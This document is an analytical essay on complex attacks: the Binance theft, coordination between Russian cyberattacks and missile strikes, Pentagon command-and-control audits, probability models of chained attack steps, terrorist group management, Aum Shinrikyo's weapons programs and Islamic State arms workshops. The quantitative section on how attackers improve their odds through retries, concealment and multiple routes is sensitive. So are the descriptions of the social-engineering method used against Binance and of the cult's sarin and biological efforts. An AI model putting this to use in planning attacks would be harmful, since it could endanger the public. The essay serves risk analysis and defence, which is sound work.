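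Both operations used a much narrower range of forces than the one over Caracas. They depended on covert logistics, in which ordinary people, such as truck drivers and sales staff, moved the weapon without knowing it. Intelligence services do this routinely. Relying on unwitting people also kept the number of fully informed people small.

### Five months inside Binance

The hackers who robbed Binance used false identities and malware. The company published an account on 3 November, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the dates. In June, an engineer on the team that manages the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the passwords, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who their colleagues were.

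In September the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fake company arranged several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start moving money.

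The theft itself was quick. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first transactions took almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while Binance was already investigating. The company lost time because it had no procedure for revoking the attackers' access and had to devise one during the theft. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion. The thieves moved the rest through some 12,000 wallets, switching every 25 seconds, so they had evidently prepared the laundering too.

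Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* that the FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, for the attack on Binance. North Korea denies it. The methods match those of earlier thefts that investigators have blamed on North Korea, including one from the crypto platform Drift earlier in 2026 that also used fake companies. This supports the FBI's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the methods have been public for years and other thieves can copy them.

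The Binance attack is the narrowest of the four cases. It combined cyber with a kind of human intelligence, although the engineers were victims who never knowingly helped. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, many of which used the same tricks. The attackers could fail repeatedly with little consequence until one approach worked, whereas a failed helicopter raid would have alerted Maduro and probably killed people.

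### Were the steps chained or simultaneous?

Each operation had a chained part and a part that ran in parallel.

| | Caracas raid | Pager operation | Spider's Web | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities joined | Intelligence, cyber, space, jamming, air power, special forces | Intelligence, front companies, manufacturing | Smuggling, drones, remote control | False identities, hacking, laundering |
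| Preparation | About five months | About two years for the pagers, ten for the radios | 18 months | About five months |
| Scale | Over 150 aircraft | Thousands of devices | 117 drones | $6.3 billion taken; number of attackers unknown |
| Coordinating body | Several US commands and agencies, with a Joint Staff cell for non-kinetic effects | Mossad | SBU | TraderTraitor, according to the FBI |
| Chained steps | Find Maduro, disable defences, land, leave | Learn what Hezbollah wants, build it, sell it | Smuggle, assemble, drive to the bases | Identify staff, infect one, reach the wallets |
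| Parallel steps | Several methods against the same defences | Thousands of explosions | Launches from separate trucks | Repeated approaches to different staff |

The planners seem to have put the parallel steps where failure was most likely. One dud pager or blocked truck didn't matter because there were others. In Caracas, jammers, bombs and perhaps hackers all attacked the same radar network, so the helicopters could have got through even if one of these had failed. Caine's remark that a single failure could endanger everything is therefore probably too strong for the air defences, though it was true of the intelligence. If the planners had had the wrong address for Maduro, the operation would have failed even if every other part had worked.

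Layering attacks also makes it hard to tell what each one contributed, even for the people who planned the operation. If radars stop working while three units are attacking them, each unit can plausibly claim to have caused the failure.

### Did Russia coordinate its cyberattacks with its missiles?

*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly* (2022) concluded that Russia's cyber operations had neither replaced conventional fighting in Ukraine nor added much to it after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* likewise found that the all-out cyberwar many had predicted never happened. Russia had capable hackers and had been inside Ukrainian networks for years, and many Western observers had expected it to combine hacking with bombs and tanks on a large scale.

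Ukrainian officials and researchers see more coordination. The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is coordinating missile strikes, cyberattacks and information operations* describes a study by researchers linked to the Ukrainian government, which found that Russia timed cyberattacks on the energy system to accompany missile strikes in late 2022. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia resorts to cyberattacks on Ukraine’s energy system before conducting massive shelling*, Ukraine's deputy energy minister describes heavy cyberattacks on the energy sector before mass strikes on the grid. The article puts the interval at 48 hours.

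Both sides cite an incident from October 2022, when Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, cut power in part of Ukraine just as several days of missile strikes began, including on the victim's city. Hurel treats the two attacks as coordinated. Mandiant, the security company that investigated the incident, said Sandworm might have had the cyberattack ready up to three weeks earlier and waited for a particular moment. But Tech Monitor reports that Mandiant didn't have enough evidence to say whether the cyberattack and the missile strikes were linked.

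Timing alone is weak evidence that Russia coordinates its cyberattacks and missile strikes on Ukraine. When missiles hit the power grid every few days, nearly any cyberattack on the grid will fall within days of a strike, even if nobody planned it. A pattern of strikes following cyberattacks by 48 hours would be more convincing if it also held in months with few strikes, and if a strike followed nearly every cyberattack. Even then, the cyber and missile units might only be working from the same target list. Such a regular interval would also give Ukraine two days' warning, which good coordination should avoid.

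Some older evidence suggests that states find it difficult to time combined operations. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied crude cyberattacks during the fighting in Syria in 2013 and eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to SWP, a German research institute, they found that the attacks were often badly timed when forces tried to combine them with conventional operations.

Institutional rivalry may explain part of this. ThePrint summarises a Carnegie Endowment paper which argues that the FSB, Russia's security service, has better hackers than military intelligence but would be very unwilling to lend them, so the two are unlikely to cooperate. In another paper in the same series, Jon Bateman finds that Russian cyberattacks had no effect on Ukraine's systems as a whole and were probably less cost-effective than missiles, or at least harder to produce in quantity. The intelligence that hackers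 gathered also brought little military benefit, because Russian artillery seems to have found its targets mainly with drones.

Experts disagree partly about what to measure. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) found no consensus among them, and those who count Russian cyber activity tend to judge it differently from those who look at its impact. Russia may well have coordinated some attacks and gained little from it. Looking beyond the incidents each side prefers to cite, I think the case for occasional coordination is reasonable, but the case that it changed the war is poor.

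### The Pentagon's attempt to connect everything

In 2019, years before the Caracas raid, the US Department of Defense began trying to make this kind of integration routine. The effort, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is meant to let commanders share data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department requested over $1.4 billion for it in the 2025 budget. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the armed services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation six years after the effort began.

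The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now mostly considered this unrealistic and unhelpful. The department had since published strategies, plans and a list of 12 functions the systems should perform, but it had no framework for deciding which investments counted or whether they were working. Officials at several regional and specialised commands couldn't explain how their own projects fitted in.

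Many of the obstacles had little to do with technology:

- Analysts in operations centres often read data from one screen and typed it into another system, partly because the data had different levels of secrecy.
- The armed services could classify information but had no authority to move it between levels of classification, which officials blamed for some of the longest delays.
- Intelligence agencies often didn't give the wider military their data at all.
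- If two allies had no agreement to share data with each other, the United States couldn't put both on the same network, even if it had agreements with each of them.

The team responsible for CJADC2 told GAO that fixing such problems was beyond its purview, and the officials GAO interviewed didn't know of anyone else working on them. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* makes a similar complaint. It contrasts CJADC2 with Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, where it is clear who has to deliver the program on time and on budget.

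Smaller groups did better. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Another experiment joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether they had the supplies for a proposed operation. But the groups running these experiments had no good way to pass on what they learned. The Soviet weapons program had the same trouble spreading what its better laboratories learned. In August, GAO (2026) reported on the Army's new command network, for which the Army had requested about $3.3 billion that year. According to MeriTalk, the Army still had no full estimate of the network's lifetime cost and no detailed schedule for which units would get it.

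The same military carried out the Caracas raid nine months after the first of these audits. The raid is consistent with the audits because planners with months to prepare for one night can get around incompatible systems by putting people in the same room, granting individual clearances and rehearsing until the handovers work. A permanent network has to work for operations nobody has thought of yet, between people who have never met.

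Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told the senators that the Caracas operation, the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and other operations showed that the military now treated cyber like any physical weapon. On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, a much larger air campaign against Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it the "most-complex" aerial operation in history, in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). According to AFCEA's *Good Offense Leads to Effective Defense During Operation Epic Fury*, Caine again credited coordinated space and cyber operations with disrupting the enemy. As with Caracas, these claims come from the officials in charge, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the cyber operations from those of the bombing. But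 three large operations in under a year suggest that the United States has a real capacity to combine domains, even without the network that the Pentagon wanted.

### What recurs

The clearest common feature of the successful cases is that the attackers gained access in advance. Before the attack, they already had a spy near Maduro, pagers in the pockets of Hezbollah members, trucks beside the air bases or malware on an engineer's computer. Getting that access took most of the preparation time, because a spy has to earn trust and a supplier has to wait for the customer to order.

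Rehearsal is also common. American troops practised on a copy of the compound, the team behind Stuxnet on a copy of the centrifuge plant, and Mossad on dummies. The Binance thieves could practise on real targets because they lost almost nothing when a fake interview failed.

The evidence that a combined operation needs a single accountable planner is more mixed. Mossad and the SBU each ran their operation from start to finish, and the rivalry between Russia's services and the Pentagon's data problems, which nobody owned, show what happens when nobody can settle disputes. But public accounts of the Caracas operation name many commands and agencies, and it isn't clear who below the president could overrule all of them. An operation may need someone with authority over every part only when the organizations involved disagree.

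The attackers in these cases also chose a narrow target and, except perhaps with the pagers, when to act. Caine's force could wait a month for better weather. Russian commanders in the middle of a long war had to keep firing whether or not the hackers were ready, so the type of war may explain their record as much as their skill at coordination does.

These patterns come mostly from successful operations, because failed plans seldom become public. Binance's count of 57 blocked attempts is a rare record of failures, but it covers only one company in one year, in the domain where attackers lose least by failing.

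## How does the number of linked steps change the odds of an attack?

The Binance thieves could fail many times and still succeed, but the force that flew to Caracas had one night to complete a series of dependent steps. Simple probability shows roughly how much this difference matters.

If an attack requires n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. With eight steps and a 0.8 chance of success at each, that probability is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the attack fails about five times in six. The 0.8 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real attack.

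The attacker could try to improve these odds in several ways:

| Change | Chance that all eight steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None: every step stays at 0.8 | 0.17 |
| One step becomes certain | 0.21 |
| Every step rises to 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Every step stays at 0.8, with one retry allowed | 0.72 |

Perfecting one of the eight steps multiplies the attack's overall chance of success by at most 1.25, to 0.210, however much the attacker spends on it, because the other seven steps can still fail. Spreading the same 20 percentage points evenly over all eight steps would raise the chance only slightly more, to 0.215. Improving every step can help far more because all eight have room to improve.

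If an attempt at a step fails 20 percent of the time, allowing one retry cuts the step's failure rate to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). A patient attacker of middling skill can therefore succeed more often than a skilled one who gets a single chance.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long a task an AI model can finish without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest chain with success probability s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For at least even odds, that allows 3 steps at p = 0.8, 13 at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore makes chains about five times as long feasible, although the improvement looks small in a test of a single step.

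### The O-ring theory

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this kind of multiplication to production. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In the model, a product requires many tasks, and its expected value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. If the quality of two tasks each falls by half, output falls by 75 percent, even if everyone else works as well as before.

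Kremer assumes that, within one chain, adding more people can't make up for a lack of skill. Two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, and two clumsy burglars may do worse than one clumsy burglar working alone.

Improving one task also helps more when people do the other tasks well. In the eight-step example, raising one step from 0.8 to certainty adds 4 percentage points to the attack's chance of success if the other steps are at 0.8, and 14 points if they are at 0.95. Kremer concludes that skilled workers end up in the same firms, which make complicated products such as aircraft, while firms with less skilled workers make simpler ones.

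If attacks work the same way, long chains should come mainly from organisations that are good at every step, and a tool that perfects one step should help those organisations most. Most large cross-domain attacks on record came from states, which fits this prediction. But states also have bigger budgets and legal cover, so the pattern doesn't show that O-ring effects are the cause.

In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* model, a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Suppose that perfecting one step of the attack frees enough effort to raise the probability of success at each of the other seven from 0.8 to 0.85. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.32 instead of 0.21. Automating one step can therefore raise the odds of success by more than the table shows, but only if the people who save time can use it on the other steps,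 and a hacker may not be able to help with laboratory work.

### What does a failed attempt cost?

An attacker who could retry without limit or penalty would eventually complete any chain whose steps are all possible. Ordinary businesses come close to having that freedom. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that hand consecutive steps to AI and repeat the whole sequence until it works. When an attempt fails, the firm loses only the time a worker spent giving instructions and checking the result.

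A secret operation also risks discovery each time it tries something. Suppose the attackers can retry as often as they like, but every attempt carries a 5 percent chance of exposure that ends the operation. Call the chance of eventually completing a step x. The attackers first have to avoid exposure, with probability 0.95. Then they either succeed, with probability 0.8, or fail, with probability 0.2, and are back where they started, with the same chance x as before. This gives

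x = 0.95(0.8 + 0.2x)

The solution is x = 0.76/0.81, or about 0.94, so eight such steps all succeed with probability 0.60. As a rough check, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the operation takes about ten attempts, and 0.95¹⁰ is also about 0.60.

The 5 percent risk of exposure per attempt is also an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The operation's probability of success is 0.90 if the risk is 1 percent, 0.35 if it is 10 percent, and 0.11 if it is 20 percent. Skill matters little once retries are unlimited. At a 5 percent risk, raising each attempt's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95 improves the overall odds only from 0.60 to 0.65. Even perfect skill gives 0.66, because the attackers still have to make eight attempts unnoticed. In this case attackers gain more from staying hidden than from improving their skill, so defenders should work on noticing failed attempts.

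The attackers also need to know when a step has failed. The firms Demirer and colleagues describe save time by checking each AI-run chain only at the end. If the covert attackers also learned the outcome only after all eight steps, and then had to start again, their chance of success would fall from 0.60 to 0.25. Each undetected mistake would lead them to take several more risky steps in an attempt that had already failed. This is one reason to rehearse out of the target's sight, as the Stuxnet team and the Caracas force did.

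### Many routes to the same target

Now suppose the attackers try five independent routes to the same goal, each with a 0.17 probability of success. The chance that all five fail is (1 − 0.17)⁵, or about 0.40, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.60. This happens to equal the result for secrecy, but the attackers reach it without improving any step.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses three labels in nine models of cyberattacks for cases where an attacker could use several techniques. The label is AND if all of them have to work, OR if one is enough and the attacker can try them all, and CHOICE if one is enough but the attacker can try only one. For two techniques that each work half the time, the chance of success is 0.25 for AND, 0.75 for OR and 0.5 for CHOICE. Trying every technique takes more people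 than trying one, so a small group often faces CHOICE where a large agency would have OR.

Many unrelated attackers can also create an OR, even if each chooses one route. Murray and colleagues estimate total harm from the number of attackers, how often each tries, how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage it does. A method that usually fails can therefore do a lot of harm if enough people try it.

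After failing to assassinate Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told the British government that "we only have to be lucky once", while the government would always have to be lucky. Wilson Center's *Book Launch* reports that Michael Levi, who wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, replied that nuclear terrorists have to be lucky at every stage, while defenders need to succeed only once. The terrorists have to obtain a weapon or the material for one, move it across borders and detonate it. Both claims can be true because the IRA was describing many separate attempts, and Levi was describing the stages within one attempt.

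### Should defences be narrow or broad?

A defender who makes one of the eight steps impossible stops the attack, however good the attackers are at the other seven. The defender doesn't need to know how the attackers carry out those other steps. Even cutting one step's odds of success from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the whole attack's odds from 0.17 to 0.02.

A defender who completely closes one of the five separate routes reduces the attackers' odds only from 0.60 to 0.52. To reduce the odds to zero, the defender has to close all five, which may take expertise in several fields.

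The claim that the worst attacks must be chained is in tension with the claim that defence must be broad, though the two often appear together. The more an attack depends on combining capabilities, the more places a specialist could stop it. This weakens the argument that only general AI could defend against cross-domain attacks.

The argument can still hold if attackers can replace a blocked link. Suppose each of the eight steps has two independent techniques, each with a 0.8 chance of working, and the attackers can try both. The attack succeeds with probability 0.72, as it did with retries. A narrow defence that eliminates one technique at one step lowers this only to 0.60. Broad defences are therefore better against chained attacks when most links have substitutes, and narrow ones are better when at least one link has none. Which condition holds will vary with the kind of attack.

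Separate routes can also share a step. If all five routes share one, the attackers' odds are 0.55, not much worse than before, but blocking that step stops all five. In a model of nuclear terrorism, the Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn identifies the security of fissile material as such a chokepoint.

Levi wants defenders to raise the odds of failure at every stage. If each of the eight steps fails 25 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, the attack's chance of success falls from 0.17 to 0.10. Adding all 40 percentage points to one step's failure rate would lower it slightly further, to 0.08. But the first few points at each stage are probably the easiest to gain, and a defender who concentrates on one step may pick one that the attackers can avoid. An Arms Control Association review of the book stresses Levi's point that weak layers can work well together. In this example, eight layers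 that each stop one attack in five together stop 83 percent of attacks.

### What the model leaves out

Steps are rarely independent, because a well-run organisation tends to be good at most of them and a badly run one at few. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of eight steps with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, for an average of 0.8. The more capable half complete the chain 66 percent of the time and the others 3 percent. Overall, 35 percent of attacks succeed, about twice the 17 percent found by multiplying the average rates, and nearly all the successes come from the more capable half. An analyst who multiplies average success rates will therefore underestimate the best attackers' chances.

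For separate routes, by contrast, correlation lowers the odds that at least one succeeds. If all five depend on the same mistaken belief about the target, they fail together, and having five is no better than having one.

Retries are also less useful if an attacker keeps failing for the same reason. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that once a language model is consistently wrong about even one step, success becomes practically impossible. Taking a majority vote over several tries doesn't help, because most of the votes are wrong in the same way. Similarly, a laboratory that lacks tacit knowledge can repeat an experiment for years without improving its odds. The 0.72 in the table is therefore right only if failures happen by chance.

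Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple adding task, along with the full plan and all the information they needed, then planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later steps. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

The formula treats each step as either a success or a failure, but real operations can succeed in part, as Ukraine's drone attack did when perhaps only two of its five strikes achieved much. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models also treat each step this way, and that a step may get easier once an attacker has done it before.

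Coordination adds its own risks. In Demirer and colleagues' model, every division of work between people requires a handover, which has a cost. If eight specialists each do one step, there are seven handovers. If each handover succeeds 95 percent of the time, the attack's chance of success falls from 0.17 to 0.12. If the specialists all have to consult one another, there are 28 pairs, and adding a ninth person makes it 36. In a covert group, each of those conversations also risks exposure.

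The probabilities assigned to each step are mostly guesses, and multiplying them magnifies disagreements. If one expert gives each of eight steps a 0.7 chance of success and another gives each 0.9, their overall estimates are 0.06 and 0.43. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the annual chance of nuclear terrorism ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. Bunn multiplied step probabilities and got a 29 percent chance over a decade. He based one input, a 20 percent chance that a group would succeed in buying nuclear material on the black market, on two groups that had tried and failed, and he acknowledged this limitation. Downes and Hobbs think such models are useful mainly for finding out where experts disagree.

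Critics also object that attackers adapt. Engineers developed this method for machines such as nuclear reactors, which don't adapt to new safety measures. The National Academies made a similar criticism of the US government's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, which treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, which killed about as many people. Attackers who find one chain too difficult may likewise switch to a simpler plan. The NotPetya malware of 2017 and the anthrax letters of 2001 did great harm without a cross-domain chain.

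## How much have non-state groups managed to integrate?

Someone must pass on instructions at each handover in a chain, and a group in hiding risks exposure whenever it communicates. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) treats this as the central management problem of terrorism. Leaders need records, messages and supervision to control their members, but each of these can also lead the police to the group.

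Leaders need control because their members often disagree with them about what to attack. Members recruited for their skill at violence tend to want more violence than helps the cause. Cells in hiding hear less about politics than their leaders do, and isolation can make them value action for its own sake. In 2005, senior leaders of al-Qaida in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, warning that people would otherwise start fighting the group in the streets. In Indonesia, the militant Noordin Top asked a commander in his own movement for men, money and explosives, but the commander refused because he understood jihad differently.

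### The price of a message

Shapiro, a political scientist, uses a simple model of the problem. The leader knows the politically best target, θ, but the operative doesn't. Even knowing θ, the operative would prefer to attack θ − d, where d measures how far the two disagree. The leader can send a message about θ, but every message makes the government more likely to identify the group and stop the attack. Disagreement also makes messages less believable, because the operative knows that a leader who expects a miss of d has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction.

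In Shapiro's model, leaders exert more control when their cause requires a careful choice of targets and when their operatives are unsure which attacks will help it. They exert less when they and their operatives disagree widely. Police pressure can increase or reduce their control, depending on whether it adds more to the disadvantages of lacking control or of exercising it. Shapiro thinks this explains why many groups have centralised after a crackdown, when one might expect them to scatter.

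The model is about choosing targets, but the same trade-off limits how complex an attack can be. A cell that picks its own bombing targets needs to exchange hardly any messages. If a hacker has to disable an alarm for another team on a particular night, they must exchange many, and each side learns something that could expose the other. A group can therefore avoid most of the risk by staying small and keeping its attacks simple.

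Some groups accept the risk instead. In October 2007, coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar, on Iraq's border with Syria, and captured records of the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaida in Iraq. Shapiro studied 109 of these documents, including 43 management reports, lists of fighters with their salaries and duties, and blank forms for tracking weapons. Anyone who received money had to sign for it and sign again to show how it was spent. One captured memo told local leaders to send in their information every week on a flash drive and, because of the security risk, to keep none of it.

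The paperwork grew as the group lost local support. One early financial report covered two months in broad categories, while a later one covered 15 days and listed every payment. This fits Shapiro's prediction that a group under political pressure will try harder to control its members. He warns that the documents are not a random sample. Captured records also overrepresent groups that keep records, since other groups leave little to study.

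Shapiro's later book, *The terrorist's dilemma*, extends the argument to many more groups. According to a review of the book, he calls al-Qaida, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, "the exception that proves the rule". Al-Qaida operated in Afghanistan with a security that terrorist groups no longer have, and he concludes that without it they can't carry out attacks on the same scale. If he is right, a group's ability to integrate depends heavily on whether anyone is pursuing it.

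### Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and little interference

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, came closer than any other known terrorist group to building a small-scale version of a state weapons program. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in 1984. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first promised to prevent the apocalypse, then to help his followers survive it, and finally decided to hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and its largest organisation was in Russia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at $1 billion. RAND's scale gives the same figure as the budget of an OC5 operation, but places well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3.

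*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of the cult's weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders in Tokyo, several of them on death row. Prison interviews lasted at most an hour, and the team could not record them. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, showed no willingness to talk, and the rules for condemned prisoners would have prevented it anyway. The account places much of the blame for that program on Endo without including his side.

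Aum recruited at universities. Besides Endo, who had trained in virology, its senior scientists included a physicist, a doctor and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya. Asahara put his lieutenants in charge of ministries modelled on those of Japan's government, including a defence agency, a finance ministry and a ministry of science and technology. Front companies bought land and chemicals, and the cult later opened a hospital, which gave it an innocent reason to buy laboratory supplies.

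The cult pursued many kinds of weapon at once:

| Effort | What Aum did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax around Tokyo, from 1990 to 1993 | No known human casualties |
| Chemical | Made the nerve agent sarin in a laboratory and built a factory to make far more | Seven deaths in Matsumoto in 1994, and 12 or 13 in Tokyo in 1995; the factory never produced sarin |
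| Small arms | Bought Russian rifles and equipment to copy them | Began manufacturing in 1994, but used no rifles in its gas attacks |
| Aircraft | Bought a Russian military helicopter and two drones, which it planned to fit with sprayers | Used none of them in an attack |
| Nuclear | Bought land in Australia to look for uranium | Sold it about a year later |
| Stolen designs | Broke into a Mitsubishi factory and an electronics company | Some arrests, and no known weapon |

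The table draws on Bleek, Danzig and colleagues, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, which describes the plan for the aircraft. The sources disagree on some results. Bleek says that Aum's attempts to assassinate people with other chemical agents all failed, but the subcommittee lists a man whom members killed with such an agent on an Osaka street in December 1994.

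Aum also ran 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, spending about $7 million and winning no seats. One of the leaders ran off with $1.5 million of the cult's money and then negotiated a payment for his silence. Asahara, who got 1,783 votes, concluded that the public wasn't worth saving and ordered his followers to obtain botulinum.

That spring, Aum coordinated an attack with a recruiting campaign. The cult fitted three trucks with sprayers to attack targets including parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases, while Asahara told followers they could escape a coming disaster by attending a seminar on a distant island. The attack was so ineffective that nobody outside the cult noticed it, but the seminar drew about 1,000 people, many of whom gave up their ordinary lives to join the cult full time.

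### Bad scientists or bad managers?

Endo was a virologist working with bacteria, which he seems to have known mainly from books. Tsuchiya also relied on published papers, but with more success. Danzig and colleagues think that chemistry depends less on tacit knowledge, the kind of skill whose absence slowed even the state biological programs. At the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

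The chemists' tests were also easier to interpret and quickly showed whether a batch was any good. The biologists never knew exactly what they had. A follower who fell into a tank of the supposed botulinum toxin nearly drowned but showed no sign of illness. Most of the mice in one test were fine too, but a few died, and the doctor who ran it thought this left some room for doubt. After failed attacks, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria.

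Aum's management made these problems worse. The group chose its scientists from believers it already trusted, whereas a company could advertise for a bacteriologist. About a dozen leaders did most of the important work themselves, including the killings. This kept the work well hidden, but it also made it unlikely that another expert would review a failing scientist's work. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to have the same difficulty unless a government helps them.

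Rank made it harder to correct mistakes. Endo owed his position largely to his religious standing and his success at fundraising, and he kept his program despite its failures. Tsuchiya, probably the cult's most capable weapons scientist, had little influence. When he objected that the leaders had chosen an inferior production method, his superior scolded him, and he concluded that he had lost the argument because of his low status.

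Asahara also set impossible targets, such as ordering the sarin factory to produce two tons a day. About 100 followers helped build and run the plant, and they worked so fast that it leaked. A serious accident followed in July 1994, and Aum shut the plant down that December. The cult had tried to recruit Russian engineers with the right experience, but none came.

The two programs can be roughly compared because they had the same leader, money and rules of secrecy. Bad management can't be the only reason the biological program failed, since the chemical program made a working weapon under the same management. Skill and the difficulty of the science must explain much of the gap. But the chemical program had a capable scientist and a product that worked in the laboratory, and it still couldn't move to factory production. Haste, rank and a lack of engineers explain that failure better than a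 lack of chemical knowledge does. The comparison can't fully separate skill from management, because Tsuchiya was better at his job than Endo was at his, but assigning Endo, a virologist, to work on bacteria was a management decision.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the program failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded from the failure that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

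### What the police interrupted

Aum faced far less pressure than the groups Shapiro describes usually do. Its members murdered a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son, and left an Aum badge in the family's home, but for years the police did not seriously pursue the cult. Japanese experts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this inaction made Aum feel invincible.

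Yet even occasional police attention did a lot of damage to Aum's weapons program. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult wrongly assumed that a raid on its weapons sites would follow, and dismantled them. In June 1994 it attacked three judges in Matsumoto who were about to rule in a case against it. The judges fell ill and the verdict was delayed, which was the attack's immediate purpose. But two weeks later a chemical leak brought police to the gates of Aum's compound, and the cult seems to have destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto, its only tested means of attack. Around the start of 1995 it also threw away its purer sarin because it feared discovery.

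Aum improvised the attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 in a hurry, because it had learned that the police were about to raid it and hoped to disrupt the investigation. Five men released impure sarin on five trains, all due at the same station in the government district within four minutes of one another. Five others served as drivers and lookouts, and the cult's intelligence minister supervised. The attack killed 12 people according to the Senate subcommittee, or 13 according to Danzig and colleagues, and sent thousands more to hospital.

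The releases were impressively synchronised, but none depended on another, and the plan did not require the helicopter, the rifles or the biological program. The attack failed to stop the police, who raided the cult within days and had arrested 398 followers by September.

Many American officials and scholars then predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) finds that, about 25 years after Aum was active, terrorists had carried out nothing on that scale with such weapons. Aum's record is only partly reassuring. Danzig and colleagues emphasise that the cult persisted, switching weapons and redesigning its equipment after each failure. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor in the inner circle, believed that it would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He could not have known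 that, but a group has time to learn from its mistakes if the police leave it alone.

### The Islamic State could manufacture in the open

The organisation that filled in the forms at Sinjar later became the Islamic State, which captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in 2014. It now had factories, a tax base and people to employ. It also controlled the local police, so it could run an arms industry without hiding it from them.

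Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, sent investigators to workshops in Mosul in late 2016, as Iraqi forces were retaking the city. They found that the Islamic State had made mortars and rockets to common specifications, so that parts from different workshops fitted together. The workshops reported on output and quality to a central authority, and a procurement network bought materials in bulk, largely in Turkey. The investigators estimated that the group had made tens of thousands of rockets and mortar rounds.

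Aum had more money per member and better-educated scientists than the Islamic State, but never got its main factory to work. Part of the explanation is that the Islamic State chose easier products. It could also put people with experience of similar work in the same workshop, inspect what they made and replace anyone whose work was bad. Its control of territory had greatly reduced the risk of the record-keeping and supervision that Shapiro describes.

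Islamic State combined some of its capabilities in battle. In Mosul, its crews flew small commercial drones to film the streets and guide suicide drivers towards Iraqi troops. The group also made chemical weapons, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that it had used mustard agent in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. But its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its bombs and guns did.

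Factories and tax offices are also good targets for aircraft because they can't be hidden. When the Islamic State lost its cities, it lost its arms industry too. The case shows that a non-state group can do some of what a state does once it has taken over a state's territory, but few groups manage to take such territory, and none has held it for long against a strong coalition.

### Crime as a salaried job

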